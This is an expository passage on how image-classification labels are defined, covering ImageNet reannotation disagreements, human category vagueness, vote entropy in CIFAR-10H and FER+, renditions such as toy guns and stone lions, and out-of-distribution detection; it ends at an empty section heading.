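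### How often the reannotations agree

Teams that make such decisions separately might label the same images differently. Kisel and colleagues checked this in 2024 by combining the available results of earlier reannotations. They found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one study, and that 33% of all validation images had identical labels in every study that reviewed them.

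The 33% is a share of all 50,000 images, including those that fewer than two studies reviewed, where agreement can't be measured. Among the 57.2% of images that at least two studies reviewed, the studies agreed on about 58% and disagreed on the other 42%, or roughly 12,100 images.

Kisel and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to different interpretations of the classes and partly to different methods. For example, one study might list an object in the background that another ignored. The comparison also applied a strict standard to the results of Northcutt and colleagues, counting only the decisions on which all five workers agreed. Where the studies agreed, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the images, so they seem to have agreed mostly on easy cases.

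### Could a better dictionary have prevented this?

Much of the evidence suggests that ImageNet's makers chose a poor dictionary, WordNet, and that a careful team can repair the damage. About 850 of the 1,000 classes fall outside the problematic groups, and merging "laptop" with "notebook computer" loses little that anyone still cares about. Some failures disappear when a class is given a less ambiguous name. ImageNet uses "sorrel" for a colour of horse, but the word more often means a plant. OpenCLIP recognised none of the pictures under that name and 98% under "common sorrel horse". Kisel and colleagues recommend that researchers develop ImageNet and WordNet together, so that the definitions and pictures continue to match.

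The class "sunglass" already had a precise definition, but the pictures did not match it, and somebody had to decide which to keep. For the ferrets, Kisel and colleagues propose several schemes, including a separate class for domestic ferrets and a single class for ferrets and polecats. Every photograph of a ferret is compatible with both of these, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as the wish to compare new results with old ones or the needs of people who want to identify wildlife. The differing rules for huskies and weasels are further evidence that pictures alone do not settle how to define a class, because the teams that wrote the rules were all careful and had access to the same pictures.

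A model's ability to tell two classes apart is only weak evidence of a real distinction between them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found pairs of classes for which annotators consistently accepted both labels, yet a strong model could tell some of these pairs apart. As with the desktop computers, the model may have learned habits in the labelling instead. Beyer and colleagues found signs of this across 253 classes with overlapping labels, including laptops and notebooks. One possible source of these habits is that two searches may return slightly different sorts of photograph even if the search terms mean the same thing.

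So repairing the classes requires decisions that can't be made from the pictures alone. Most of these decisions are about which meaning to attach to a name. Once a team has chosen "kayak" as the meaning, nobody hesitates over which boats to include. The cases show that the ground truth depends on stipulation, but few show that a concept such as "kayak" or "cat" is itself unsettled in Waismann's sense.

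Volkov and colleagues' experience suggests that some doubt remains even after a team has chosen its definitions. They expected earlier research on ImageNet's problems to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, which trained annotators could then apply. But questions in the group chat and comparisons between annotators kept revealing cases that the guidelines did not cover, and the team revised names, definitions and rules during annotation. They concluded that nobody can annotate a dataset of this size reliably in one pass.

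A second pass over part of the data seems to confirm this. Kisel and colleagues (2026) returned to 2,972 images for which their annotators had rejected the original label. The annotators now saw four suggestions in random order, without knowing which came from their own team's earlier labels, the original label or each of two models. For images where the team had assigned a single label and one of the models, GPT-4o, had given a different valid answer, annotators completely abandoned the team's label in 50.6% of cases. However, these images were unusually difficult, and the figure does not separate changes of definition from ordinary slips such as overlooking an object.

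Volkov and colleagues expect only minor further revisions for these 50,000 images. An earlier version of the dataset had no valid class for 4.7% of them, according to its public description, and the later paper gives 3.8%. New images can still raise cases that nobody foresaw. The team does not claim that its definitions suit even ImageNet's own training images, because annotators wrote them to fit the validation set.

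## Whether models are uncertain where people disagree

Even careful annotators using the same definitions disagree about some pictures. A classifier can in principle flag such cases by splitting its probability between two classes. If models did this for the pictures people disagree about, engineers could use the probabilities to find borderline cases and send them to a human reviewer. Testing whether they do requires a record of how people disagree.

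### Human inconsistency about categories

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, for example whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The 30 students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members such as a chair (furniture) and about unrelated things such as a cucumber (not furniture). They disagreed about things of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about them.

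Changes in one person's answers matter because people could disagree with each other merely by having sharp but different definitions of furniture. Someone with a sharp definition should give the same answer twice.

*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalyzed 482 of these items and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's typicality and the share of students who accepted it as a category member. For 324 items, about two thirds, this share was between 5% and 95%. The lists included many doubtful items, so this proportion can't be generalized to everyday things.

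*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) explains the pattern with a threshold model. A person compares a thing with a prototype, an idealised member of the category, and answers "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. The comparison can include function and origin as well as appearance. Both the judged similarity and the threshold vary a little from one occasion to the next. This variation doesn't change the answer for robins or penguins, which are both well past the threshold for "bird" even though robins are more typical, but it can easily change the answer for bookends.

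The 1998 paper fitted this equation to the data:

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × T

T is an item's typicality on a scale that runs up to 10, adjusted for differences between the category lists. The normal curve converts z into a predicted share of "yes" answers, which is about 12% for a typicality of 3, 50% for 5.1 and 86% for 7. The predicted share rises smoothly with typicality, with no point at which membership begins.

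The fit is good, but 36 items were well off the curve. Fewer students accepted whales as fish than the whales' typicality predicted, and more accepted tomatoes as fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more to a thing's underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs to the category.

### Measuring disagreement over images

Two image datasets have enough votes per picture to study this kind of disagreement. One is CIFAR-10H, which adds human votes to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, deer, horse and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 of the test images into the ten classes. The team dropped 14 workers who failed too many attention checks, which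 left 511,400 votes, about 51 for each of the 10,000 images.

The other dataset, FER+, contains about 35,000 small grey photographs of faces. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, asked ten workers to assign each face one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. Some images have fewer than ten usable votes. In a sample of images, the majority label from three workers matched the majority label from all ten for only 46% of images, and it took seven workers to exceed 80%.

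The usual measure of disagreement is normalised entropy. If there are K classes and p_i is the share of votes for class i, then

H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K] / log K

A class with no votes adds nothing to H. H is 0 when everyone chooses the same class and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all K classes. Suppose 26 people call a CIFAR-10 image a cat and 25 call it a dog. The shares are 0.51 and 0.49, the numerator is 0.693, and dividing by log 10 (2.303) gives an H of 0.301. The table compares this with other votes.

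| Dataset | Votes | H |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (10 classes) | 51 cat | 0 |
| CIFAR-10H | 50 cat, 1 dog | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10H | 26 cat, 25 dog | 0.301 |
| FER+ (8 classes) | 9 surprise, 1 fear | 0.156 |
| FER+ | 5 surprise, 5 fear | 0.333 |

The mean is 0.075 for CIFAR-10H, roughly what two stray votes in 51 would produce, and 0.247 for FER+.

### Eight models on the same images

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight small classifiers from three families on each dataset, using one label per training image. They compared the models with the human votes on the test images. In the table, "unanimous" means all the people, or all eight models, chose the same class.

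| People | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Divided | Divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi emphasise the second row, the half of CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed but the models agreed. They call this a critical failure because a system that sends images for human review only when models disagree would classify all of these automatically.

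The 50.4% exaggerates the problem, because a single stray vote in 51 is enough to count people as divided. If every picture were clear and each voter clicked a wrong label 2% of the time, the chance of all 51 votes agreeing would be 0.98⁵¹, or 35.7%, which is also the share of CIFAR-10H images on which people were unanimous. Disagreement has far fewer chances to arise among eight models than among 51 voters. Most of the models got only 8 of the 5,044 images wrong.

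Random slips at that rate would give a mean entropy of only about 0.04, but the actual mean is 0.075. People must also have disagreed more seriously on some images.

A fairer measure is the rank correlation between human and model uncertainty, which accounts for how much people disagreed. It is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For single models, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight models raised it slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

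The models tend to be less certain where people disagree, but the tendency is weak on CIFAR-10H and moderate on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ models learned from majority votes, whereas each CIFAR-10 training image had only one original label. The tendency may also be weaker on CIFAR-10H because many of its images differ by only one or two stray votes, so their order by level of disagreement is largely due to chance, which no model could predict.

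The paper also reports what happens if a system accepts every answer with an average confidence above 0.95. The system would accept 84.0% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49.1% of the FER+ images. Mean human entropy on the accepted images is 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+, where 0.156 is equivalent to one dissenting vote in ten. These figures imply means of about 0.17 and 0.33 for the images below the threshold, which the system would send for review. Human disagreement is therefore two to three times higher on those images, but the system would still accept many images that people had disagreed about.

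### Training on the votes

Ordinary training does not teach a model to be uncertain about images that people disagree about. Suppose that 60% of voters call an animal a deer and 40% call it a horse, but the training label is just "deer". The usual logarithmic penalty is 0.51 if the model gives deer 0.6 and horse 0.4, but only 0.02 if it gives deer 0.98 and horse 0.02. Training reduces this penalty, so it pushes the model towards certainty.

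The alternative is to train on the vote shares, known as soft labels. If q_i is the model's probability for class i, the penalty becomes

−[p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + p_K log q_K]

The model that gives deer 0.6 and horse 0.4 now gets a penalty of 0.67, and the nearly certain model gets 1.58. A model gets the lowest possible penalty when its probabilities equal the vote shares.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the CIFAR-10H images, with and without soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder test that, for example, labeled zebras as "horse". The models trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They also held up better against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a classifier.

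The benefit was similar for faces. Barsoum and colleagues found that training on the full distribution of votes raised accuracy by more than one percentage point over training on the majority label, even though the test counted only the majority emotion as correct. The minority votes must therefore have contained useful information about the faces.

Collecting 51 votes per image is expensive, and it may be possible to get closer to human uncertainty without them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learn to classify images and, at the same time, to estimate how probable an image is given the training set. This second task is called generative training. It raises the overall level of a network's scores for familiar-looking images, which softmax ignores.

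Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the weight on the generative task from 0 to 1 in the same network design. The probabilities came closest to the CIFAR-10H votes at a weight of 0.8, although the networks were not trained on those votes. They suggest that people hesitate over images that look unusual, which a network trained only to classify does not need to detect. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Their measure of fit is the soft-label penalty above, which can also improve if an overconfident model becomes less confident about everything. So the result does not establish that the networks trained on both tasks were uncertain about the images people disagreed about.

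### Models that answer in words

Multimodal language models don't choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers often measure their uncertainty by asking the same question several times, grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy across the groups. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that this method can miss visual ambiguity. In one example, a model answered "pouch" every time, but the dataset's answer was "bag". When the team slightly altered the image between attempts, the model also answered "bag" and "pocket".

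Rewording the question also produced varied answers, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the picture, so the researchers recommend altering only the image. This seems a useful way to uncover hidden uncertainty, but they judged it by how well it predicted wrong answers and did not compare it with human votes. That comparison matters in their own example, where some people might accept both answers because a pouch is arguably a kind of bag.

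Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, found that most multimodal language models of early 2025 overstated their confidence. On one test of image understanding, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 32 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason with images. Like Ta and colleagues, they measured confidence against correct answers, so a model could do well on such a test and still be certain about pictures people disagree about.

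### What a split vote can mean

Suppose 30 people call a vehicle in a tiny photograph an automobile and 21 call it a truck. The picture may be too blurred to show which it is, some people may have clicked carelessly, or the vehicle may be somewhere between the two. The soft label and its entropy are the same in each case.

If people who disagree about a photograph would agree on a sharper version, they only lack information. This probably explains much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H, since Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. A model that is confident about such an image may just be better than people at recognizing tiny pictures.

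Singh and Pakrashi found that the second most popular answer in CIFAR-10H was usually a related class, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. Careless votes should be scattered over unrelated classes, because the CIFAR-10H team shuffled the positions of the labels. This suggests that haste does not explain most of the larger splits. Careless votes should also mostly disappear if the same people answer again with more time and better pay.

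If well-informed and careful people still disagree, they may define the category differently, or the category may be unsettled. A retest like the one in the 1978 experiment can help distinguish these two explanations, but neither CIFAR-10H nor FER+ includes one.

In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) had some students answer "true" or "false" to a list of statements, while others could also say that they were unsure. Both groups answered again a week later. For general knowledge, the "unsure" option raised the consistency of definite answers from 82% to 90%, apparently because people know which facts they don't know. For category membership it made no difference (82% and 81%), and a larger experiment with 62 students confirmed this. Only about half of the "unsure" answers about categories stayed the same, compared with 80% for general knowledge.

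This is some evidence that doubt about a category differs from ordinary ignorance, but the test alone can't identify an unsettled category. The extra option also didn't help with statements about the students' own lives, many of which must have been true or false regardless of what the students remembered.

Disagreements about faces are harder to sort this way. Nobody recorded what the people in the FER+ photographs felt, and a face may show two emotions at once, such as happiness and surprise, although each worker could choose only one. A split vote could therefore mean that workers couldn't tell what the person felt, that the face showed a mixture of emotions, or that workers had different ideas of what contempt looks like. Similar problems arise when people vote on moral cases.

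Vote entropy is a particularly poor guide to open texture. The CIFAR-10H workers had to choose one of ten classes and could not answer "none of these". If 51 of them had seen a hoverboard, all might have chosen "automobile" as the nearest option. The entropy would then be 0, even if nobody had settled whether a hoverboard is an automobile.

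## Drawings, toys, statues and other renditions

An annotator looking at a photograph of a stone lion outside a library can be certain that the object is carved stone and that it depicts a lion. The annotator may still not know whether the label "lion" is correct, and neither a sharper photograph nor a visit to the library would help. Toys, drawings and other renditions can raise the same difficulty for almost any class.

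### Fake guns and stone lions

The linguist Hans Kamp called an adjective privative if the noun it modifies never applies to the thing described. A fake gun, for example, is apparently not a gun. "Stone" has this effect only with some nouns, since a stone lion is not a lion but a stone bridge is a bridge.

Bradley Franks proposed in 1995 that a noun such as "gun" carries central features (it fires bullets, it is metal, its function is to kill) and diagnostic features that people use to recognise a gun (a trigger, a barrel, a handle). "Fake" negates the central features and keeps the diagnostic ones, which fits a plastic replica well.

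In *Fake Guns and Stone Lions* (1999), Coulson and Fauconnier argue that whether a gun is fake does not depend on its features alone. An old, rusty gun that no longer fires has lost a central feature, but people probably wouldn't call it a fake, even if a robber used it. If someone bought the same gun because it could not hurt anyone, and planned to frighten a shopkeeper with it, people probably would call it a fake. A fake need not look like a gun, either. In 1997 a robber received an 18-year prison sentence, although his only "gun" was a zucchini hidden in his jacket.

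Coulson and Fauconnier conclude that "fake" describes a relation between what the user of an object intends and how an audience would react if the object were real. They explain "stone lion" by conventions of representation. People know how to match the parts of a sculpture, a sketch or a photograph with the parts of the thing it depicts, and they call the depiction by that thing's name. If a girl in a park draws a statue of a lion, "stone lion" can also refer to her drawing.

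On this account, a labeller often cannot tell from the object alone which label is right. The rusty gun would look the same in photographs in both stories, but in one of them it is a fake because of the buyer's plans, which the photographs would not show. Calling the statue a lion is legitimate wherever the convention applies, but the account does not determine whether it applies in a dataset.

Del Pinal (2015), in *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, gives a more formal theory, in which a noun has one component that determines what it applies to and another that describes what those things are typically like. The second component has up to four parts.

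| What is typical | "lion" | "gun" |
|---|---|---|
| Material and parts | the substance of a lion | the parts of a gun |
| Appearance | looks like a lion | looks like a gun |
| Purpose | none | shooting |
| Origin | born as a lion | somebody made it for shooting |

These descriptions don't define the noun. A gun that has never worked is still a gun, and so is one of a strange shape. But adjectives can operate on them. Leaving out the logical notation, Del Pinal's entry for "fake" gives the following result:

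x is a fake gun = x is not a gun, and nobody made x for shooting, and somebody made x to look like a gun

"Counterfeit" works similarly, except that somebody made the object to both look and function like the real thing. "Artificial" requires only that somebody made the object to function like the real thing, so an artificial heart need not look like a heart. Del Pinal considers dropping the "is not" condition for "artificial" because people he asked had unstable intuitions about whether an artificial leg is a leg.

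A labeller would therefore be wrong to label a fake gun "gun". The stone lion is different. Del Pinal accepts the linguist Barbara Partee's explanation that listeners avoid reading a phrase in a way that makes it apply to nothing. They believe no living lion is made of stone, so they widen "lion" to include representations of lions. If a newspaper reported that scientists had made literal stone lions, readers would return to the narrow sense and imagine animals.

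Partee explains "fake gun" in the same way, since the question "Is that gun real or fake?" seems to make sense only if "gun" can cover both. Del Pinal disagrees about "fake gun", but grants that people often use "gun" loosely when pointing at something that merely looks like one. So "lion" has a narrow sense that excludes the statue and a wide sense that includes it, and a one-word class name doesn't show which sense a dataset's makers meant. The problem is similar to the one with "tiger cat", but it affects hundreds of classes in the same way.

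Del Pinal's theory is less helpful with the toy gun. The toy was made to look like a gun and was not made for shooting, but the entry also requires that it not be a gun. Whether it is a gun depends on a component that Del Pinal deliberately leaves unanalysed.

People's judgements about such phrases are also less uniform than Kamp's definition implies. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) use people's five-point ratings of 798 phrases, given in answer to questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" People typically accepted a fake watch as a watch, but never accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill. Their ratings of a fake crowd varied widely. The fake watch is a problem for Del Pinal's entry, though one could reply that people take "fake watch" to mean a real watch with a fake brand name.

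People can have an answer even for an unfamiliar rendition, and they often agreed about phrases that were presumably new to them. Raters mostly gave similar ratings to "counterfeit scarf", for example, which never occurs in a large collection of web text. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested whether people could be relying on familiar cases, such as knowing that a counterfeit watch is still a watch. Such analogies reproduced the ratings for most phrases but not all, so the researchers think people also work out the answer from the two words' meanings.

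### How datasets treat renditions

Two well-known tests, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, count renditions as examples of what they depict, so the correct answer for a drawing of a lion is "lion". ImageNet-R consists of 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, sculptures and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch consists entirely of drawings. Both are meant to test whether a classifier still recognises things when their usual colours and textures are missing.

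Strong models can often name what a drawing or other rendition depicts. The figures that Volkov and colleagues used to estimate label errors imply that GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 both gave the test's own label for about 72% of the images in ImageNet-R and 56% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. But these tests only measure whether a model can name what a picture depicts, so a model could get every image right without being able to tell a drawing of a lion from a photograph of one.

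In ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues gave toys and drawings an attribute called "rendition" in addition to the class label. For example, an ImageNet photograph of a woollen cucumber now has the labels "cucumber" and "wool" and the "rendition" attribute. A similar attribute, "reflection", marks objects that appear in a mirror or on water.

The class "triceratops" shows why a dataset cannot exclude all renditions. Nobody can photograph a living triceratops, so Volkov and colleagues treat every image in the class as a rendition. Mounted skeletons may be an exception, since some contain real fossil bones. If only real animals counted, the class would have no correct images, or almost none. In practice the label "triceratops" already covers renditions, so excluding them from "lion" would mean labelling two animals in the same dataset by different rules.

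Renditions are rare in ImageNet. Of the 31,448 validation images with a single class, 410 (1.3%) are marked as renditions and have no other attribute. The table compares accuracy on these 410 images with accuracy on all the single-class images.

| Model | All single-class images | Renditions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.86% | 75.61% | −2.25 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.97% | 74.63% | −1.34 |
| Gemma 4 | 74.48% | 72.93% | −1.55 |
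| SigLIP2 | 89.11% | 84.88% | −4.23 |
| DINOv3 | 88.97% | 81.71% | −7.26 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.78% | 79.02% | −9.76 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.76% | 84.88% | −5.88 |
| EVA-02 | 91.52% | 87.32% | −4.20 |

The three multimodal language models, at the top of the table, lost the least. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps a model recognise stylised objects. This is plausible, but models that learn from both text and images have usually also been trained on far more pictures from the web, presumably including more drawings and toys. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. EVA-02, which the paper groups with the supervised models, lost no more than SigLIP2, which learned from captions.

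With only 410 images, chance could move a score of 75% by about 4 points in either direction, so the language models may not be worse at renditions. EfficientNetV2's drop of almost 10 points is too large to explain this way. The two columns also cover different mixtures of classes, which could also affect the differences, since triceratops alone could supply up to 50 of the renditions. Despite its larger drop, EfficientNetV2 still named more of the renditions correctly than GPT-5.4 did.

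### Telling a rendition from the real thing

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether models can tell real things from lookalikes, which ImageNet-R does not test. They collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories, including cats, spiders, cars and houses, for a dataset called RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"). About 500 images show real members of a category. The other 700 show toys, sculptures, drawings, or accidental resemblances such as an animal shape in a random pattern.

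The model was a version of CLIP, which turns any image or text into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. If a text describes an image well, their vectors should point in similar directions. Cohen and colleagues began by comparing each image with two prompts and choosing the closer one. The best pair was "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", with "cat" replaced by the relevant category. It gave the right answer for 81% of the images. Other wordings did much worse, down to 58%, which is roughly what a program would score by always answering "lookalike".

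Next they tried to find the difference between real things and lookalikes in the images themselves, without using words. For each category k they computed

d_k = (average vector of the lookalikes) − (average vector of the real things)

To test the method on spiders, they averaged this difference over the other 15 categories and measured how closely each spider picture matched the average. They labelled a picture a lookalike if it scored at least 0.22. This rule was correct for about 88% of images. So in CLIP's vectors, toy cars seem to differ from real cars in somewhat the same way as toy spiders differ from real spiders.

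Finally they combined the two methods. They took the vector p of a single prompt and shifted it along the averaged direction d:

v = (1 − α) × p ± α × d

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the direction's weight. Accuracy reached about 95% when α was about 0.75, which gives the direction three times the weight of the prompt. CLIP's vectors therefore already contained much of the distinction, and the prompts alone were a poor way to extract it.

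The 95% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several prompts, thresholds and values of α and reported the best result. They also used a small version of CLIP from 2021. Current models may do much better, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested them in a comparable way.

A second experiment shows how loosely CLIP matches ordinary nouns to images. Cohen and colleagues used it to search Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web images, and had online workers judge the top five results. When the search text was the category name alone, only 23% of the results showed a real example. Putting "a photo of a real" before the name raised the share to 66%, and shifting that prompt towards "real" raised it to 83%. The workers disagreed about some animals. For the category "cat", they were split on whether a serval, a small African wild cat, was a real cat, a lookalike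 or something else. That disagreement was about which animals the word "cat" covers, rather than about renditions.

### Robots and imitation objects

Mistaking a picture for the thing it shows matters more when a machine acts on its labels. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Their two-armed robot had to pack laundry detergent from a conveyor belt. The researchers replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. The difference was obvious from the side, but from the camera above the belt, the photograph looked almost like the real package.

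OpenVLA and DexVLA, which used only ordinary camera images, tried to pick up the detergent. DexVLA kept trying and failing. PointVLA is DexVLA with additional input from a depth camera, which measures how far away each visible point is. It detected that the space above the belt was empty and did not reach.

The concept of detergent is settled here, and for a packing robot, a picture of detergent does not count as detergent. The models lacked information that one more sensor could supply. A depth camera would help less with a plastic imitation, which has the same shape as the original.

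In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) tested how eight open models describe imitations that have the right shape. A camera on a robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above, and each model described every object in a few words. The researchers compared these descriptions with their own using CIDEr, which measures shared wording (higher is better). Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on the real tools, scored 1.43 on them and 0.60 on the printed objects, while BLIP-2 fell from 0.94 to 0.13. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another described a plastic bolt as a firearm.

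Tavella and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar colours, textures and materials. That is probably part of the reason, but the two sets contained mostly different objects. Only the hammer, screwdriver and adjustable wrench appeared in both. Six of the ten printed objects were nuts and bolts, which may be harder to recognise from above than pliers or tweezers, whatever the material.

The researchers described one printed object as a "plastic green hammer", which treats it as a hammer. Del Pinal's theory supports this, because "plastic" only adds a property, and a plastic gun, unlike a fake gun, is still a gun. A stricter label might be more useful for a robot that has to drive in a nail.

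### One toy gun and three tasks

Suppose a camera system at a school gate, which alerts a guard when it detects a gun, captures an image of a realistic toy gun. If the system is meant to prevent shootings, the toy is not a gun and the alert is a false alarm. But an image can't show whether the object fires, so the designers may prefer to label anything that could be a gun as "gun" and leave the guard to check. The school may also want to prevent threats, which can be made with a toy. Coulson and Fauconnier remark that robbers use guns to threaten more often than they fire them, and that on this view a fake gun might have the essential feature of a gun.

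Another system sorts the pages of a toy catalogue. Everything in the catalogue is a toy, so the label "toy" is useless, while "gun" separates the toy gun from the trucks and dolls. The third system searches for drawings of guns, so the photograph doesn't match, though a drawing of the same toy might.

So "gun" is the right label in the catalogue, wrong in the search for drawings, and right or wrong at the gate depending on what the school wants the gate to do. The three designers label the toy differently because their systems have different purposes, not because any of them knows more about it. Designers face the same choice when they decide how a driving system should treat a statue of a pedestrian, or how a content filter should treat an AI-generated nude.

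This may mean that the label was never really unsettled and the annotator just hadn't been told the task. Some evidence supports this. In their 2024 paper, Ross and colleagues also used 28 phrases, each with two short stories, one written to make people answer "yes" and the other "no". Most people gave the intended answers. For example, a fake crowd of paid actors is more of a crowd than one of painted dummies. The larger language models of the time followed the stories about as well as people did.

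Someone has to choose the task for which a photograph is classified. ImageNet had no particular use beyond testing classifiers, so the choice between the narrow and the wide sense of "lion" remained open. Naming a task can settle which sense to use, but the choice of task is then indeterminate. This is still progress, because people can give reasons for choosing a task or a rule. A school can weigh the harm of missing a weapon against the harm of frightening a child who has a toy, but it has no comparable way of arguing about what "gun" means in general.

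The attribute in ReImageNet lets a dataset record "gun" and "rendition" separately, so each user can decide later whether to count a toy gun as a gun. This works as long as it is clear which objects are renditions, and sometimes it isn't. A toy drum makes a noise when a child hits it, so it may be a small drum as well as an imitation of one.

A task can also fail to settle a case that its designers did not foresee. Suppose the school has decided that its gate should stop weapons and let toys through, and a child arrives with a toy that fires soft gel pellets, which don't harm skin but can injure an eye. The guard knows what the object is and what the gate is for, but the school has not yet decided whether it counts as a weapon.

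## Objects of a sort the model was never trained on

The guard at the school gate could tell that the school's rule did not cover the gel-pellet toy. A classifier cannot recognize such a gap, because it assigns every picture to one of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to add this ability by flagging any image that belongs to none of the classes a model has learned, so that a person can check the image or a machine can stop.

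### New kinds and new looks

If a model has learned to tell cats from dogs, a picture of an airplane differs from its training data by showing a new kind of object, which researchers call a semantic shift. A cartoon of a cat shows a known kind in a new way, which they call a covariate shift. Users normally want the system to flag the airplane but still label the cartoon "cat".

Whether a picture shows a new kind of object or a new look for a familiar kind may depend on the dataset's labelling rule. A stone lion is a new look if the dataset counts statues of lions as lions, and a new kind if it doesn't. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses the renditions in ImageNet-R as examples of new looks, which fits ImageNet-R's labelling rule.

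### Scores and measures

Most detectors are additions to a finished classifier. They compute a score s(x) for each image x, accept the image as known if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise flag it. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, p_K

where p₁ to p_K are the classifier's probabilities for its K classes. The idea is that a classifier should be less certain about an object from outside its list. It need not be, as in the earlier example of a hoverboard that received a probability of 0.798 for "revolver".

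The other main family of methods uses features, the numbers that a network computes just before the class scores. Images of the same class usually have similar features. Let f(x) be the features of image x, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to class c is

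d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = −(the smallest d_c(x) over all classes c)

The term Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies a lot. Suppose there are two independent features with variances of 4 and 1. An image 2 units from the class average on the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it is 2 units away on the second feature instead, the squared distance is 2²/1 = 4, and the detector is more likely to flag it.

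Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random new one. If three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two new ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The second measure, for which lower is better, is FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%. It is the share of new images that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of known images.

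### Doubt between known classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither softmax probabilities nor feature distances measure whether an object falls outside the known classes. Softmax probabilities reflect uncertainty about which known class applies, and feature distances reflect how unusual the features are. A classifier trained only on known classes does not have to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

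The features a network learns may not distinguish a new kind of object from the ones it was trained on. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy, but when it was tested on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', since training had never required it to separate the two animals. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained only on automobiles and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks.

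Doubt between known classes causes the opposite error. ImageNet photographs that show several objects tend to get low maximum probabilities, because more than one answer is correct. Li and colleagues used the labels of Beyer and colleagues to identify such photographs and compared them with images of truly new classes. The AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only about 0.6. A detector can therefore give a photograph of a mouse beside a keyboard the same novelty score as an object from a class it was never trained on. Human vote entropy has a similar weakness, as the hoverboard example showed.

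In a test of 14 models on three sets of new images, maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the new images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images. Three related scores also wrongly accepted more than 60% on average.

### Why the usual remedies fell short

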